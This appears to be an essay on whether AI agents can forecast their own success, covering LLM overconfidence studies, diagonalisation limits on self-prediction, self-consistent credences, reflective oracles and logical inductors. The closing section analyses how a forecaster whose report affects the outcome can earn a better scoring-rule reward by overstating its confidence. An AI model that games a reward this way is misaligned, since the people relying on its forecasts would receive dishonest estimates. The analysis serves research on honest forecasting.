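In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks from BigCodeBench. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at discriminating between tasks they would solve and tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models were not generally better, although the Claude models showed a trend towards less overconfidence and better discrimination. The researchers had to switch off hidden reasoning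 in some models because those models could otherwise have solved the task before giving a probability.

In a second experiment, the models could accept or refuse each of nine programming contracts in turn, gaining a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. The researchers chose contracts so that each model could complete about half. The models' choices were roughly rational given their forecasts, but they overestimated their chances of success and so accepted too many contracts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit.

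### Forecasts made during the work

An agent's forecasts can get worse even as it learns more about the task. Barkan and colleagues tested ten models on 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, asking for a new probability of success after every tool use. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. At first they got better at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from the ones they wouldn't, because their confidence rose quickly on the former. But their confidence slowly rose on the others too, and they ended up worse at telling the two apart than when they started. Most of the OpenAI models got better at this distinction as they worked, but only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident.

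*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite movement on 100 harder repairs from SWE-bench Pro. A second copy of the same model estimated the first copy's chance of success before the work, at several points during it, and after seeing the finished repair. Each cell below gives the average forecast, followed by the AUROC.

| Model | True success rate | Before | A quarter done | Three quarters done | After |
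| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70%, 0.62 | 67%, 0.53 | 47%, 0.53 | 73%, 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99%, 0.53 | 87%, 0.49 | 67%, 0.64 | 77%, 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64%, 0.64 | 58%, 0.62 | 17%, 0.52 | 61%, 0.55 |

All three models became less confident as they worked, and by the three-quarter mark Opus 4.5 was too pessimistic on average. But confidence fell almost equally on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. The forecasts of GPT-5.2 Codex and Opus 4.5 moved closer to the actual success rates, but only Gemini got better at distinguishing tasks that would succeed from tasks that would fail.

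The difference in study design may explain why confidence fell here and rose for the Sonnet models. Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy of the model to review the work and look for signs of confusion, whereas Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work. The studies also used different models and tasks. The AUROC figures are imprecise because they come from only 100 tasks, and GPT-5.2 Codex's 0.62 has a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.75.

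Telling the reviewer to search for bugs in the finished repair reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2 Codex, a statistical correction worked better. It adjusts every forecast with a fixed formula fitted to known results. This cut the calibration error, which is the average gap between forecasts and success rates within groups of similar forecasts, from 0.42 to 0.01. Such a formula keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it cannot improve discrimination.

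### Training a model to forecast failure

Everything so far concerns models that received no special training in forecasting their own success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at each step its probability c of eventually succeeding. The main part of the reward for a forecast was one minus its Brier score, or 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true probability is p, the expected reward is

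1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²,

which is greatest when c = p, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating.

In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, four versions of this training cut the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of that improvement did not require the model to tell which attempts would succeed. The untrained model's average forecast was 47.5%, but only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, partly because failed attempts lasted longer. A model that learned to forecast 5.7% every time would have a calibration error near zero but an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level.

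Discrimination improved less, with AUROC rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79 over the first three steps. Hathidara then separated two abilities that this figure combines. The trained model was better at recognising which tasks it would fail, even at its first step, but not detectably better at telling which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, it improved at this second ability over the first three steps, although the gain disappeared over the whole attempt.

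Over a whole attempt in ALFWorld, a simple rule that lowered the forecast with every step distinguished successes from failures at least as well as any of the trained versions. The rule works because time spent without finishing is evidence that the attempt will fail, just as five hours without a timetable can lower the timetable agent's forecast. That evidence is missing in the first few steps, where the rule did no better than chance.

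### Overestimating both time and success

An agent can overestimate how long a task will take and still be overconfident about the result. In their preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to rate their finished programs from 0 to 100. Both models had overestimated how long they would take on average, and both overrated their scores by about 20 points.

Skipping checks can make an agent's forecasts of both its working time and its chance of success too high. Suppose an agent expects to spend an hour on a timetable and gives itself an 80% chance of success. After 20 minutes it has a timetable that looks right, and it stops without checking, so it misses that one teacher has to be in two rooms at once. Sol's behaviour partly fits this account. On the program-rebuilding tasks it tended to stop after about half an hour and gave itself scores in the mid-90s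 on several runs that scored below 50. Opus 5 worked for much longer on the same tasks and usually underrated its results. But stopping early can't explain most failures if, as in the time-keeping experiment, much longer runs usually earn the same score. Often the agent may lack the ability to do the task or to see what is wrong with its answer.

The two errors can also partly offset each other. The probability that an agent has a correct result by a deadline is the probability that it stops by then, multiplied by the probability that its result is correct if it does. Suppose an agent puts these at 0.5 and 0.8, when the true figures are 0.9 and 0.35. It forecasts a 40% chance of a correct result by the deadline, and the true chance is about 32%. Someone who checked only that combined forecast would find a modest error, although the agent badly underestimated its chance of stopping in time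 and badly overestimated its accuracy.

### How good could the forecasts be?

A low AUROC doesn't by itself show that a forecaster reasons badly. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of solving each task in one half of a set and a 20% chance for each task in the other half. A forecaster that knew each task's chance would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be only 0.62, because the agent would still fail most of the easier tasks and solve some of the harder ones. GPT-5.2 Codex's forecasts before starting work had the same AUROC, but they averaged twice its success rate, and chance does not explain an error that large over 100 tasks.

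A reasoner with no record of its results could make such an error without being irrational, but the error is harder to defend once the reasoner has seen its results. In the contract experiment, the models still forecast success rates above 50% after failing about half of the contracts whose results they had seen.

Chance doesn't limit the timetable agent in this way. The agent needs to know how well it can forecast in the steps it can spare. None of these experiments compared a model's forecast with the best possible forecast from the same information in the same number of steps, so we can't tell from them how much of the error better reasoning would remove.

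## Can an agent work out its own output in advance?

An agent that reasons about its own code without error may still be unable to predict its output in time to use the prediction. Working out the output may take as long as running the code, and the prediction may change what the agent does next. A short proof about deadlines uses both facts.

### The self-defeating predictor

No program can take the code and data of any agent, together with a deadline of T steps, and always predict correctly within T/2 steps whether the agent will finish its task by step T. For any program that tries to do this by answering "yes" or "no" within T/2 steps, we can build an agent that it gets wrong.

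The new agent, which we can call the contrary agent, has to print a timetable that is already in its memory. This takes 10,000 steps. But first it runs the predictor on its own code and data, with a deadline of one million steps. If the predictor outputs "yes", the agent idles until the deadline has passed. If it outputs "no", the agent prints the timetable at once. The agent needs a copy of its own code to do this, and a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938 guarantees that we can write such a program.

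| Predictor's output | What the contrary agent does | Finished by step one million? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Yes" by step 500,000 | Idles until after the deadline | No |
| "No" by step 500,000 | Prints the timetable by about step 510,000 | Yes |
| Nothing by step 990,000 | Is still running the predictor | No |

In the first two cases, the predictor is wrong. In the third, the right answer is "no", and the predictor may eventually output it, but far later than the programmer promised. Turing's proof about programs that run forever uses the same trick, called diagonalisation. The slow test of running the agent for all T steps still works for every agent.

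The proof rules out a fast predictor that is right about every agent, but a correct early forecast of a particular agent is still possible. No agent can make every fast predictor wrong, because for any one agent, task and deadline, either a program that always outputs "yes" or one that always outputs "no" is right, and both take one step. This doesn't help someone who doesn't know which program is right.

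A second program can easily predict the contrary agent by running the first predictor on it and reversing the output, which gives the right answer soon after step 500,000. We could then build another agent that runs the second program and makes its prediction wrong, and so on. A fast predictor can avoid all errors if it is allowed to output "don't know". For example, it could spend 100,000 steps looking for a proof that the agent will or won't finish, and output "don't know" if it finds neither.

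### Is a decision harder to predict than to make?

In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), the physicist Seth Lloyd used a theorem of this kind to explain why people feel free. He argued that predicting one's own decision is strictly harder than making it, so that even a deterministic reasoner will not know its decision beforehand. The theorem comes from a 1965 paper by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns.

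Lloyd considers "deciders" that answer yes or no to a problem within a time limit T, where silence counts as no. He numbers the deciders and the problems. Let f(d, k) be 1 if decider d answers yes to problem k in time, and 0 otherwise. Now define

g(k) = 1 − f(k, k).

Suppose some method could compute every value of f within the time limit. A decider could then use it to compute g within the limit too, since reversing an answer takes almost no time. That decider has a number, m. Its answer to problem m is f(m, m), because f records what every decider answers. But the decider computes g, so its answer is also 1 − f(m, m). Since f(m, m) is either 0 or 1, it can't equal 1 − f(m, m), so the supposed method doesn't exist. Hartmanis and Stearns also showed that a method with a time limit of order T² can compute g.

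Any general method for predicting deciders must therefore take longer than T on some decisions. Lloyd states this accurately in his proof, but elsewhere he also writes that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must, on average, do at least as much computation as we do, and that a decider cannot know her decision beforehand without effectively simulating the whole process. The theorem supports neither claim, because it would still hold if a method were slow on one decision in a billion and nearly instant on the rest.

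Lloyd himself gives a good counterexample. For years he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew all along what he would order. She didn't have to simulate his deliberation, because she had seen what he ordered many times before, and he could have used the same record to predict his own order.

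The theorem also doesn't rule out predictions by others. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) points out that Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob to predict him, provided she doesn't tell him the prediction before it comes true.

### Simulating oneself

An agent without a useful record might try to predict its behaviour by simulating itself. Suppose the timetable agent begins by simulating its own entire run, and each simulated step takes two real steps. By step 800,000, the simulation has reached step 400,000. Within it, a second simulation has reached step 200,000 and a third has reached step 100,000, and no agent at any level has started on the timetable because each is still simulating its own run.

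The agent can escape this regress by simulating only its search for a timetable and leaving out the part of its code that makes forecasts. But a search of 600,000 steps would take 1.2 million steps to simulate, which is more than the whole budget. And if the simulation found a clash-free timetable, the agent would already have one to hand in.

In *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, Syrakos (2024) argues that a computer could not predict its own complete state even with more efficient methods. If it predicted itself at twice the speed at which it runs, then after 5 seconds its memory would contain a description of its state at 10 seconds. That state would contain a description of its state at 20 seconds, which would contain one of its state at 40 seconds, and so on without end. Syrakos concludes that a finite memory would have to hold an infinite amount of information, unless the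 computer is idle and all its states are the same.

This argument assumes that the computer uses one bit of memory now to represent each bit of its memory later, but some futures have much shorter descriptions. A program that adds one to a counter at every step can calculate the counter's value at step 500,000 with a single addition. The completion claim also concerns only one fact about the agent's future, so the agent can predict it without describing the rest of its memory.

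Shortcuts of this sort depend on regularities in the code. Suppose the timetable agent has a list of 12,000 arrangements, knows that at least one is free of clashes, and needs at most 50 steps to check each. It can work out with one multiplication that it will finish within 600,000 steps, without knowing which arrangement will work. A harder search may offer no such guarantee. With 40 lessons and 30 possible times for each, there are about 10^59 arrangements, and the same multiplication gives an upper limit so far above the deadline of one million steps that the agent learns nothing about whether it will finish in time.

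### The paradox of predictability

Philosophers discussed similar limits before Hartmanis and Stearns published their theorem, mostly in debates about free will. Their starting point was determinism, the thesis that the state of the world at one time and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the positions of all things, and could therefore calculate the entire future. The paradox of predictability arises when this intelligence has to tell its prediction to a device that does the opposite. Even a simple device with no randomness can do this. For example, a box that flashes red if someone enters the prediction "green" and green if someone enters "red" makes every prediction it receives false.

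In 1950 Karl Popper argued that a machine could not fully predict its own future, even under the deterministic laws of classical physics. One of his reasons was that the machine could not contain enough information about itself, including a description of its own describing. He also appealed to Gödel's theorem, which implies that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper suggested that a machine could not predict whether it would later be able to answer a question about the consistency of its own information. But a machine need not take up that question. If a programmer makes it print an error message whenever the question comes up, its response is easy to predict. Popper's first reason, like Syrakos's argument, counts against complete self-prediction but does not rule out more limited forecasts.

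From 1960 onwards, the brain researcher Donald MacKay concentrated on what a person making a choice could believe about it. Suppose an observer examines your brain and works out that you will choose tea. If you come to believe this, your brain is no longer in the state the observer examined, so the prediction may no longer apply. MacKay concluded that until you choose, no single description of your choice is correct for both you and the observer, and he called the choice logically indeterminate. But a prediction can be true even if believing it would have made it false. If the observer writes "tea" in a sealed envelope and you then choose tea, the prediction was true when the observer wrote it. MacKay did identify a limit on what you can correctly believe about your choice beforehand, although some predictions remain correct even when you believe them.

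Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, tried to show that some choices are unpredictable even if the predictor keeps the prediction secret. He imagined a "contrapredictive" person, who gains more from proving the predictor wrong than from picking the best option instead of the worst. This person knows all the predictor's data and can repeat the predictor's calculation before choosing. If the data imply that the person will choose option A, the person discovers this and chooses something else. Scriven concluded that the data must either contain a falsehood or imply no prediction. A guess might still be right, but the predictor would have no reason to trust it.

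Scriven used an experiment to answer the objection that a person could not defy a prediction made by someone who knew everything about them. An observer guesses aloud whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and Scriven turns it the other way. An all-knowing observer would also have had to name one of the two directions, so each guess has an even chance of matching what that observer would have said. After ten rounds Scriven has defied every guess, and there is only 1 chance in 1,024 that none of them matched the all-knowing observer's prediction.

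Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, objected in 1966 that the outcome depends on how much calculating each side has time to do. The predictor has to work through the contrapredictive person's reasoning, which includes repeating the predictor's own calculation. The person likewise has to work through the predictor's reasoning, which includes a calculation about the person. If each needs more time than the other has used, no pair of time limits lets both finish. Scriven assumes that both can finish. If only the predictor has enough time, it can predict the choice. If only the person has enough time, the predictor fails for lack of time, and a faster one might have succeeded.

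This is a strong objection to the version with a secret prediction, but it doesn't affect the box with the red and green lights. If the predictor has to enter "red" or "green" at noon and the box flashes at one minute past, the box only has to flash the other colour. A faster predictor would therefore still be wrong.

Wolpert, in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems, Part I*, proved a more general result that doesn't depend on speed either. In the simplest case, one computer has to state what a second will output, and the second has to output the opposite of what the first will state. They can't both succeed, even if they are infinitely fast and have the right answers in advance. Wolpert extends this argument to observation, control and memory of past events, and shows that no device can be infallible at any of them. As with the proof about deadlines, a device may still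 answer most questions correctly.

### Unpredictable but determined

None of these arguments shows that determinism is false. Scriven thought determinism was compatible with his result, because someone could still explain the choice exactly after the event. He therefore proposed that philosophers stop defining determinism as predictability in principle.

But he is wrong to claim that complete data would imply no prediction. Suppose the predictor is programmed to enter "green" if it can't find a prediction that would come true. It finds none, so at noon it enters "green", and a minute later the box flashes red. The laws and the starting conditions imply both events, and an outside observer who doesn't communicate with the box could calculate them. The predictor could calculate them too, but it still couldn't make the right entry, because entering "red" would make the box flash green.

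Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, gives two reasons why a predictor that is part of the universe cannot match the intelligence Laplace imagined. First, it can never have all the relevant information. However many past events it knows about, Newtonian physics allows something else to exist that would change the outcome, such as an approaching object. To deduce the future, the predictor would also have to know that its list of events is complete, and no amount of observation can establish that. Second, the prediction is itself one of the causes of the event, so the predictor would have to predict its own prediction first.

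Syrakos objects to explaining the paradox by missing information, using an example with five dominoes in a row. A predictor who knows the whole setup must announce whether the last domino will fall by placing a heavy block in one of two slots. To announce "it will fall", the predictor must put the block where it props the domino up, and to announce "it will stand", where it lets the domino fall. Either announcement will therefore be false, although the predictor lacks no information. According to Syrakos, the paradox is an instruction that nobody could carry out, like being told to find a number x that equals x + 1.

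The timetable agent supports Syrakos on this point. It has its complete code and data, and nothing outside can interfere with its run, so Ismael's first reason doesn't apply, but her second does. Syrakos adds that the block's position is a prediction only by an observer's convention, and that a different convention could remove the paradox. That is less helpful for an agent that uses its own forecasts, because its code determines which part of its memory the planning routine reads as a forecast and how the routine responds, whether or not anyone interprets it.

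Ismael also criticises Lloyd for a "detour through computational limitations". She argues that a person who could quickly predict their own decision could use the prediction to decide otherwise, so their inability to predict it has nothing to do with how long the calculation takes. This is right about the contrary agent, which would defeat even an instant prediction. But the timetable agent doesn't try to prove its forecasts wrong. If it forecasts at step 800,000 that the search will fail, it switches to the crude timetable, and the completion claim is then false, as forecast. Its main problem is the one Lloyd describes, because for a hard search it may have no way to get a definite answer before it has to choose.

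A programmer could prevent the forecast from affecting the run by ensuring that the rest of the code never reads it. The agent could then never make its forecast wrong by reacting to it, but it also couldn't use the forecast to decide whether to switch.

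## What should an agent believe when its belief affects the outcome?

If an agent's planning code reads its forecast, the chance that the agent finishes on time depends partly on that forecast. Let p be the agent's credence that it will finish its timetable by the deadline, and let f(p) be the chance that it does so given that credence. The timetable agent uses no randomness, so "chance" here means a frequency. f(p) is the fraction of timetables the agent finished on time across a large number of similar schools for which it had credence p.

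A credence is self-consistent if it equals the chance of the event, given that the agent holds that credence. If f(p) is the chance of the event when the agent's credence is p, a self-consistent credence is a fixed point of f, where f(p) = p. An agent that knows f and holds any other credence can tell whether its credence is too high or too low.

### One self-consistent credence, several or none

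Suppose that the more confident an agent is that it will finish, the more steps it spends on extras, such as giving teachers fewer gaps between lessons. Suppose also that if its credence that it will finish is p, its chance of finishing is f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. With a credence of 0.9 it would finish only 45% of the time, and with a credence of 0.2 it would finish 80%. Solving p = 0.9 − 0.5p gives 0.6, the only self-consistent credence.

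The agent can also reach 0.6 by repeatedly replacing its credence with the chance that results from it. Starting from 0.9, it moves to 0.45, then 0.675, 0.5625 and 0.619, halving its distance from 0.6 each time. This works because the chance changes only half as much as the credence. If the chance were 1 − p, the self-consistent credence would be 0.5, but an agent that started at 0.9 would alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 forever.

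A self-consistent credence always exists if f is continuous, meaning that the chance never jumps as the credence changes. The chance can't be below 0 when p is 0 or above 1 when p is 1, so the graph of f starts on or above the diagonal line where chance equals credence and ends on or below it. An unbroken curve that does this must meet the line. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses Brouwer's theorem to extend this result to forecasts with any finite number of outcomes. It also uses Banach's theorem to show that there is only one self-consistent forecast if the chances always change by less than some fixed fraction of the change in the forecast.

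Now suppose that confidence helps. An agent whose credence p is below 0.5 first prepares the crude timetable as a fallback, which usually leaves too few steps for the good one. Its chance of finishing is 0.2 if p is below 0.5 and 0.9 otherwise, so credences of 0.2 and 0.9 are both self-consistent. Continuity guarantees a solution, but it isn't necessary, since this f has two solutions despite its jump at 0.5.

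A continuous f can also have several fixed points. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system forecasts how likely a bank run is, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be correct. The 60% forecast is unstable because repeated correction moves nearby forecasts away from it. A forecast of 70% would make the chance of a run 71.8%, and further corrections would lead to 90%. Corrections starting from 50% would lead to 10%.

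Finally, suppose that an agent's chance of success drops sharply once its credence reaches a threshold. If its credence that it will finish a school is at least 0.5, it takes on a second school at the same time, and its chance of finishing the first is 0.2. If its credence is lower, it doesn't take on the second school, and its chance is 0.9. Every credence of 0.5 or more is then too high and every lower credence is too low, so none is self-consistent. The contrary agent, which does the opposite of a predictor's forecast, is the extreme case, with chances of 0 and 1.

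The programmer can restore a solution by adding a weighted coin toss. If the agent's credence is exactly 0.5, it leaves the second school alone with probability w and takes it on with probability 1 − w. A credence of 0.5 is self-consistent if

0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.5,

which gives w = 3/7. The agent now needs a source of randomness, and it has to hold a credence of exactly 0.5, since at 0.5001 it would take on the second school for certain. A less delicate version raises the probability of taking on the second school steadily from 0 at a credence of 0.49 to 1 at a credence of 0.51. This makes f continuous, and a credence of about 0.501 is self-consistent.

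| Effect of confidence | Chance of finishing | Self-consistent credences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hurts smoothly | 0.9 − 0.5p | 0.6 |
| Helps | 0.9 if p is at least 0.5, otherwise 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.9 |
| Hurts abruptly | 0.2 if p is at least 0.5, otherwise 0.9 | None |
| Hurts abruptly, with a coin toss at 0.5 | 0.2 above 0.5, 0.9 below, 0.5 at exactly 0.5 | 0.5 |

Syrakos describes a person who tries to refute a probabilistic forecast of their behaviour by always doing whatever it rates least likely. If the forecast gives each of two options 50%, neither is the least likely. A person who then tosses a fair coin to choose makes the forecast correct.

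### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) lets programs reason about one another without contradiction by having an oracle sometimes answer at random. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it couldn't compute itself. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is greater than p and "no" if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random, with any probability of "yes".

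Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program's probability of outputting 1 is above 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Like the contrary agent, the program makes either definite answer wrong. But if the oracle says "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and in that case the rules allow the oracle to answer at random.

The agent whose chance of finishing drops abruptly when it becomes confident could use the oracle in the same way. It asks whether its chance of finishing is above 0.5 and takes on the second school if the answer is "yes". The oracle can answer "no" with probability 3/7 without contradiction, so the randomness comes from the oracle instead of the agent's own code. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets these conditions for all such questions at once, but their proof doesn't provide a program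 that an agent with a deadline could run.

The main use of these oracles is in game theory. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. If both players were deterministic programs that could predict each other perfectly, whichever was due to lose would switch, so no pair of choices would be stable. With a shared reflective oracle, both play heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues show that players who use such an oracle to choose the act with the best consequences always reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) also gives all players the same reflective oracle, so they can reason about one another's strategies without an infinite regress.

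Reflective oracles guarantee consistency, but they don't pick out one answer when several are consistent. Suppose an agent asks the oracle whether its chance of success is above 0.5, and confidence helps, so the chance is 0.9 if the oracle answers "yes" and 0.2 if it answers "no". The oracle is then consistent if it always answers "yes", always answers "no", or answers "yes" with probability 3/7, which makes the chance exactly 0.5.

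### Credences about one's own credences

A logical inductor can form reasonable credences about its own credences without an oracle or random numbers. Garrabrant and colleagues treat its credences as the daily prices of tickets that each pay one dollar if a sentence is true. The traders that buy and sell these tickets are betting strategies, and none of them can exploit the inductor without limit.

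The introspection theorem says that a logical inductor learns what its own credences are. Take a list of sentences φ₁, φ₂ and so on that a fast program can write out, and write Pₙ for the credences on day n. Choose lower and upper limits aₙ and bₙ, which may vary with the prices, and small margins δₙ that shrink towards zero. There are then errors εₙ, also shrinking towards zero, such that on every day n:

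- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies outside the range from aₙ − δₙ to bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ.

Let φₙ be the statement that the agent will finish school n on time, and let the limits be 0.6 and 0.9. If the inductor's credence in φₙ is 0.72, it eventually becomes almost certain that its credence is between those limits. If its credence is 0.4, it eventually becomes almost certain that its credence is outside them. A credence of 0.6001 can fall within the theorem's margin, in which case the inductor may be unsure. The theorem gives no useful bound on how quickly the inductor learns this, so it guarantees nothing about any one school.

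When a sentence is about the credence it will receive, a small difference in that credence can change whether the sentence is true. Let χₙ be the sentence "On day n, this sentence will have a probability below 0.8." If the credence is below 0.8, the sentence is true, and if it is 0.8 or more, the sentence is false. No credence is self-consistent, as also happens when an agent's chance of success drops abruptly as its confidence rises. Garrabrant and colleagues' paradox-resistance theorem proves that, for any rational threshold between 0 and 1, the credence in such sentences tends to the threshold. Here, the day-n credence Pₙ(χₙ) tends to 0.8 as n grows.

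The traders force the price to the threshold. If the price were below 79 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy a ticket on each of those days. The sentence would be true each time, so the ticket would pay a dollar and the trader would gain at least 21 cents. If the price were above 81 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could sell tickets that never paid out and gain at least 81 cents each time. Either trader would make unlimited profits, which a logical inductor's prices don't allow. The same argument works for any margin around 80 cents, so the price must tend to 80 cents.

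A trader that bought at any price below 80 cents and sold at 80 cents or more would profit every day. Garrabrant and colleagues exclude that strategy by requiring a trader's purchases and sales to change continuously with the price. A continuous trader that buys at 79 cents and sells at 81 must do neither at some price in between. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues give for computing a logical inductor's prices uses Brouwer's theorem to find ones at which the traders can gain almost nothing, and the theorem would not apply if traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling.

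A buyer who pays about 80 cents gains about 20 cents if the sentence is true and loses about 80 cents if it is false, so buying breaks even if the sentences are true 80% of the time. If they were reliably true more often than that, traders would buy and push up the price. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the fraction of true sentences keeps returning close to 80%. Tiny differences in the price determine whether each sentence is true, and no efficient trader can predict those differences well enough to profit, so to traders each sentence is like the toss of a weighted coin. Afterwards, anyone with enough computing power can calculate the exact price and check whether the sentence was true.

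### When several credences would be right

An agent that benefits from confidence may know f exactly and still not know whether to believe 0.2 or 0.9, because it can learn from f only that either belief would be correct if the agent held it. The philosopher David Velleman calls this kind of latitude epistemic freedom. Holton explains in *Free Will XV* that Velleman thinks an intention is a belief that one will do something, which comes true because one holds it. Someone choosing between tea and coffee could correctly believe "I will have tea" or "I will have coffee", although the two beliefs contradict each other. According to *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, Velleman's account is meant to explain a feeling of freedom or openness.

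If Velleman is right, the agent can't decide what to believe just by following the rule that one should believe whatever the evidence supports. One reply is that an agent can know that a belief would be true if the agent held it, but still have no grounds for the belief beforehand. Before it settles on a credence, the agent has no more evidence for a 90% chance than for a 20% chance. This reply makes either credence harder to justify, but it doesn't show that some third credence would be correct.

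An outside observer can still use evidence to make a forecast. If the agent has settled on a credence of 0.9 in half of similar cases and 0.2 in the other half, the observer should forecast a 0.55 chance that it finishes. The agent can't simply adopt that forecast, because a credence of 0.55 would make its chance of finishing 0.9.

An agent with more than one self-consistent credence might choose the one with the best expected accuracy. The expected Brier score of a self-consistent credence p is p(1 − p), and lower scores are better. A credence of 0.2 has an expected score of 0.16 and a credence of 0.9 has one of 0.09, so an agent that wants accurate beliefs should choose 0.9. In general, this rule selects the credence furthest from 0.5.

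That is a poor reason for choosing a belief that affects the world. If an unconfident agent had a 5% chance of finishing instead of 20%, its most accurate credence would be 0.05, with a score of 0.0475. It would score better by expecting to fail, and would then nearly always fail. In the bank example, forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected score, although the bank's customers would much prefer the first.

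In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves raised a deeper objection to choosing beliefs for their accuracy. In one of her examples, Emily can plainly see a child in front of her, and ten other children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she is certain that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out, so her best forecasts for them have a total expected Brier score of 10 × 0.25, or 2.5. If she is certain that there isn't, all ten will come out. She can then predict all ten correctly, and her total score is 1, for being completely wrong about the child in front of her. Lower scores are better, so by this measure she should deny what she can see.

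Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, reply that we should judge a state of belief differently from the act of adopting it. The act can be good for its effects, but a belief is supposed to fit the world as it is, and Emily's belief about the child in front of her doesn't. This is a good reason to reject her belief. It is less useful to an agent whose confidence raises its chance of success, since probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9 would each fit the world if the agent held them.

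In that case the agent can reasonably and honestly choose 0.9 because it wants to finish the timetable. If confidence instead makes the agent waste steps on extras, an agent certain it would fail would finish 90% of the time, so its credence would be far too low. Any other part of its code that used the credence, for example to tell the school when to expect the timetable, would rely on a bad estimate. It would be better to change the code so that the forecast no longer affects how many steps go to extras. If the agent spends none, its chance of finishing is 0.9 whatever it believes, so it can believe 0.9.

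### Rewarding honest forecasts

Someone who wants an accurate forecast from an agent might reward it with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the highest expected score when they report their true credence. The Brier-based reward Hathidara used is one example. But most work on such rules assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. Researchers call a forecast performative if it affects the event.

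By the formula behind Hathidara's reward, the expected Brier penalty for reporting r when the chance is f is

f(1 − f) + (r − f)².

A forecaster who can't influence the outcome can reduce only the second term, by reporting honestly. A forecaster whose prediction affects the outcome can also reduce the first term, by making the event more predictable.

Suppose the chance of finishing is 0.3 + 0.5r, where r is the reported probability, so a more confident report raises the chance. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.6, which has an expected squared-error penalty of 0.24. Reporting 1 raises the chance to 0.8 and lowers the expected penalty to 0.20. The forecaster therefore scores best by claiming certainty when the chance is 80%. If a more confident report instead lowers the chance, so that it equals 0.9 − 0.5r, the best report is 0.575, although the chance is then 0.6125.

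Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem can arise with every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning any rule under which only an honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts don't affect the outcome. For each such rule, there is an f whose only self-consistent forecast doesn't earn the best score. If f is smooth and drawn at random under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it gives some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1. This happens with the Brier score because moving a small distance away from an honest forecast worsens the expected score in proportion to the square of that distance, but usually changes the event's predictability in proportion to the distance itself. A small enough move in the direction that makes the event more predictable therefore improves the score.

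They also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes and a randomly chosen linear influence. Over 948 trials, the average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. This was a toy model, and we don't know how strongly real forecasts influence what they predict.

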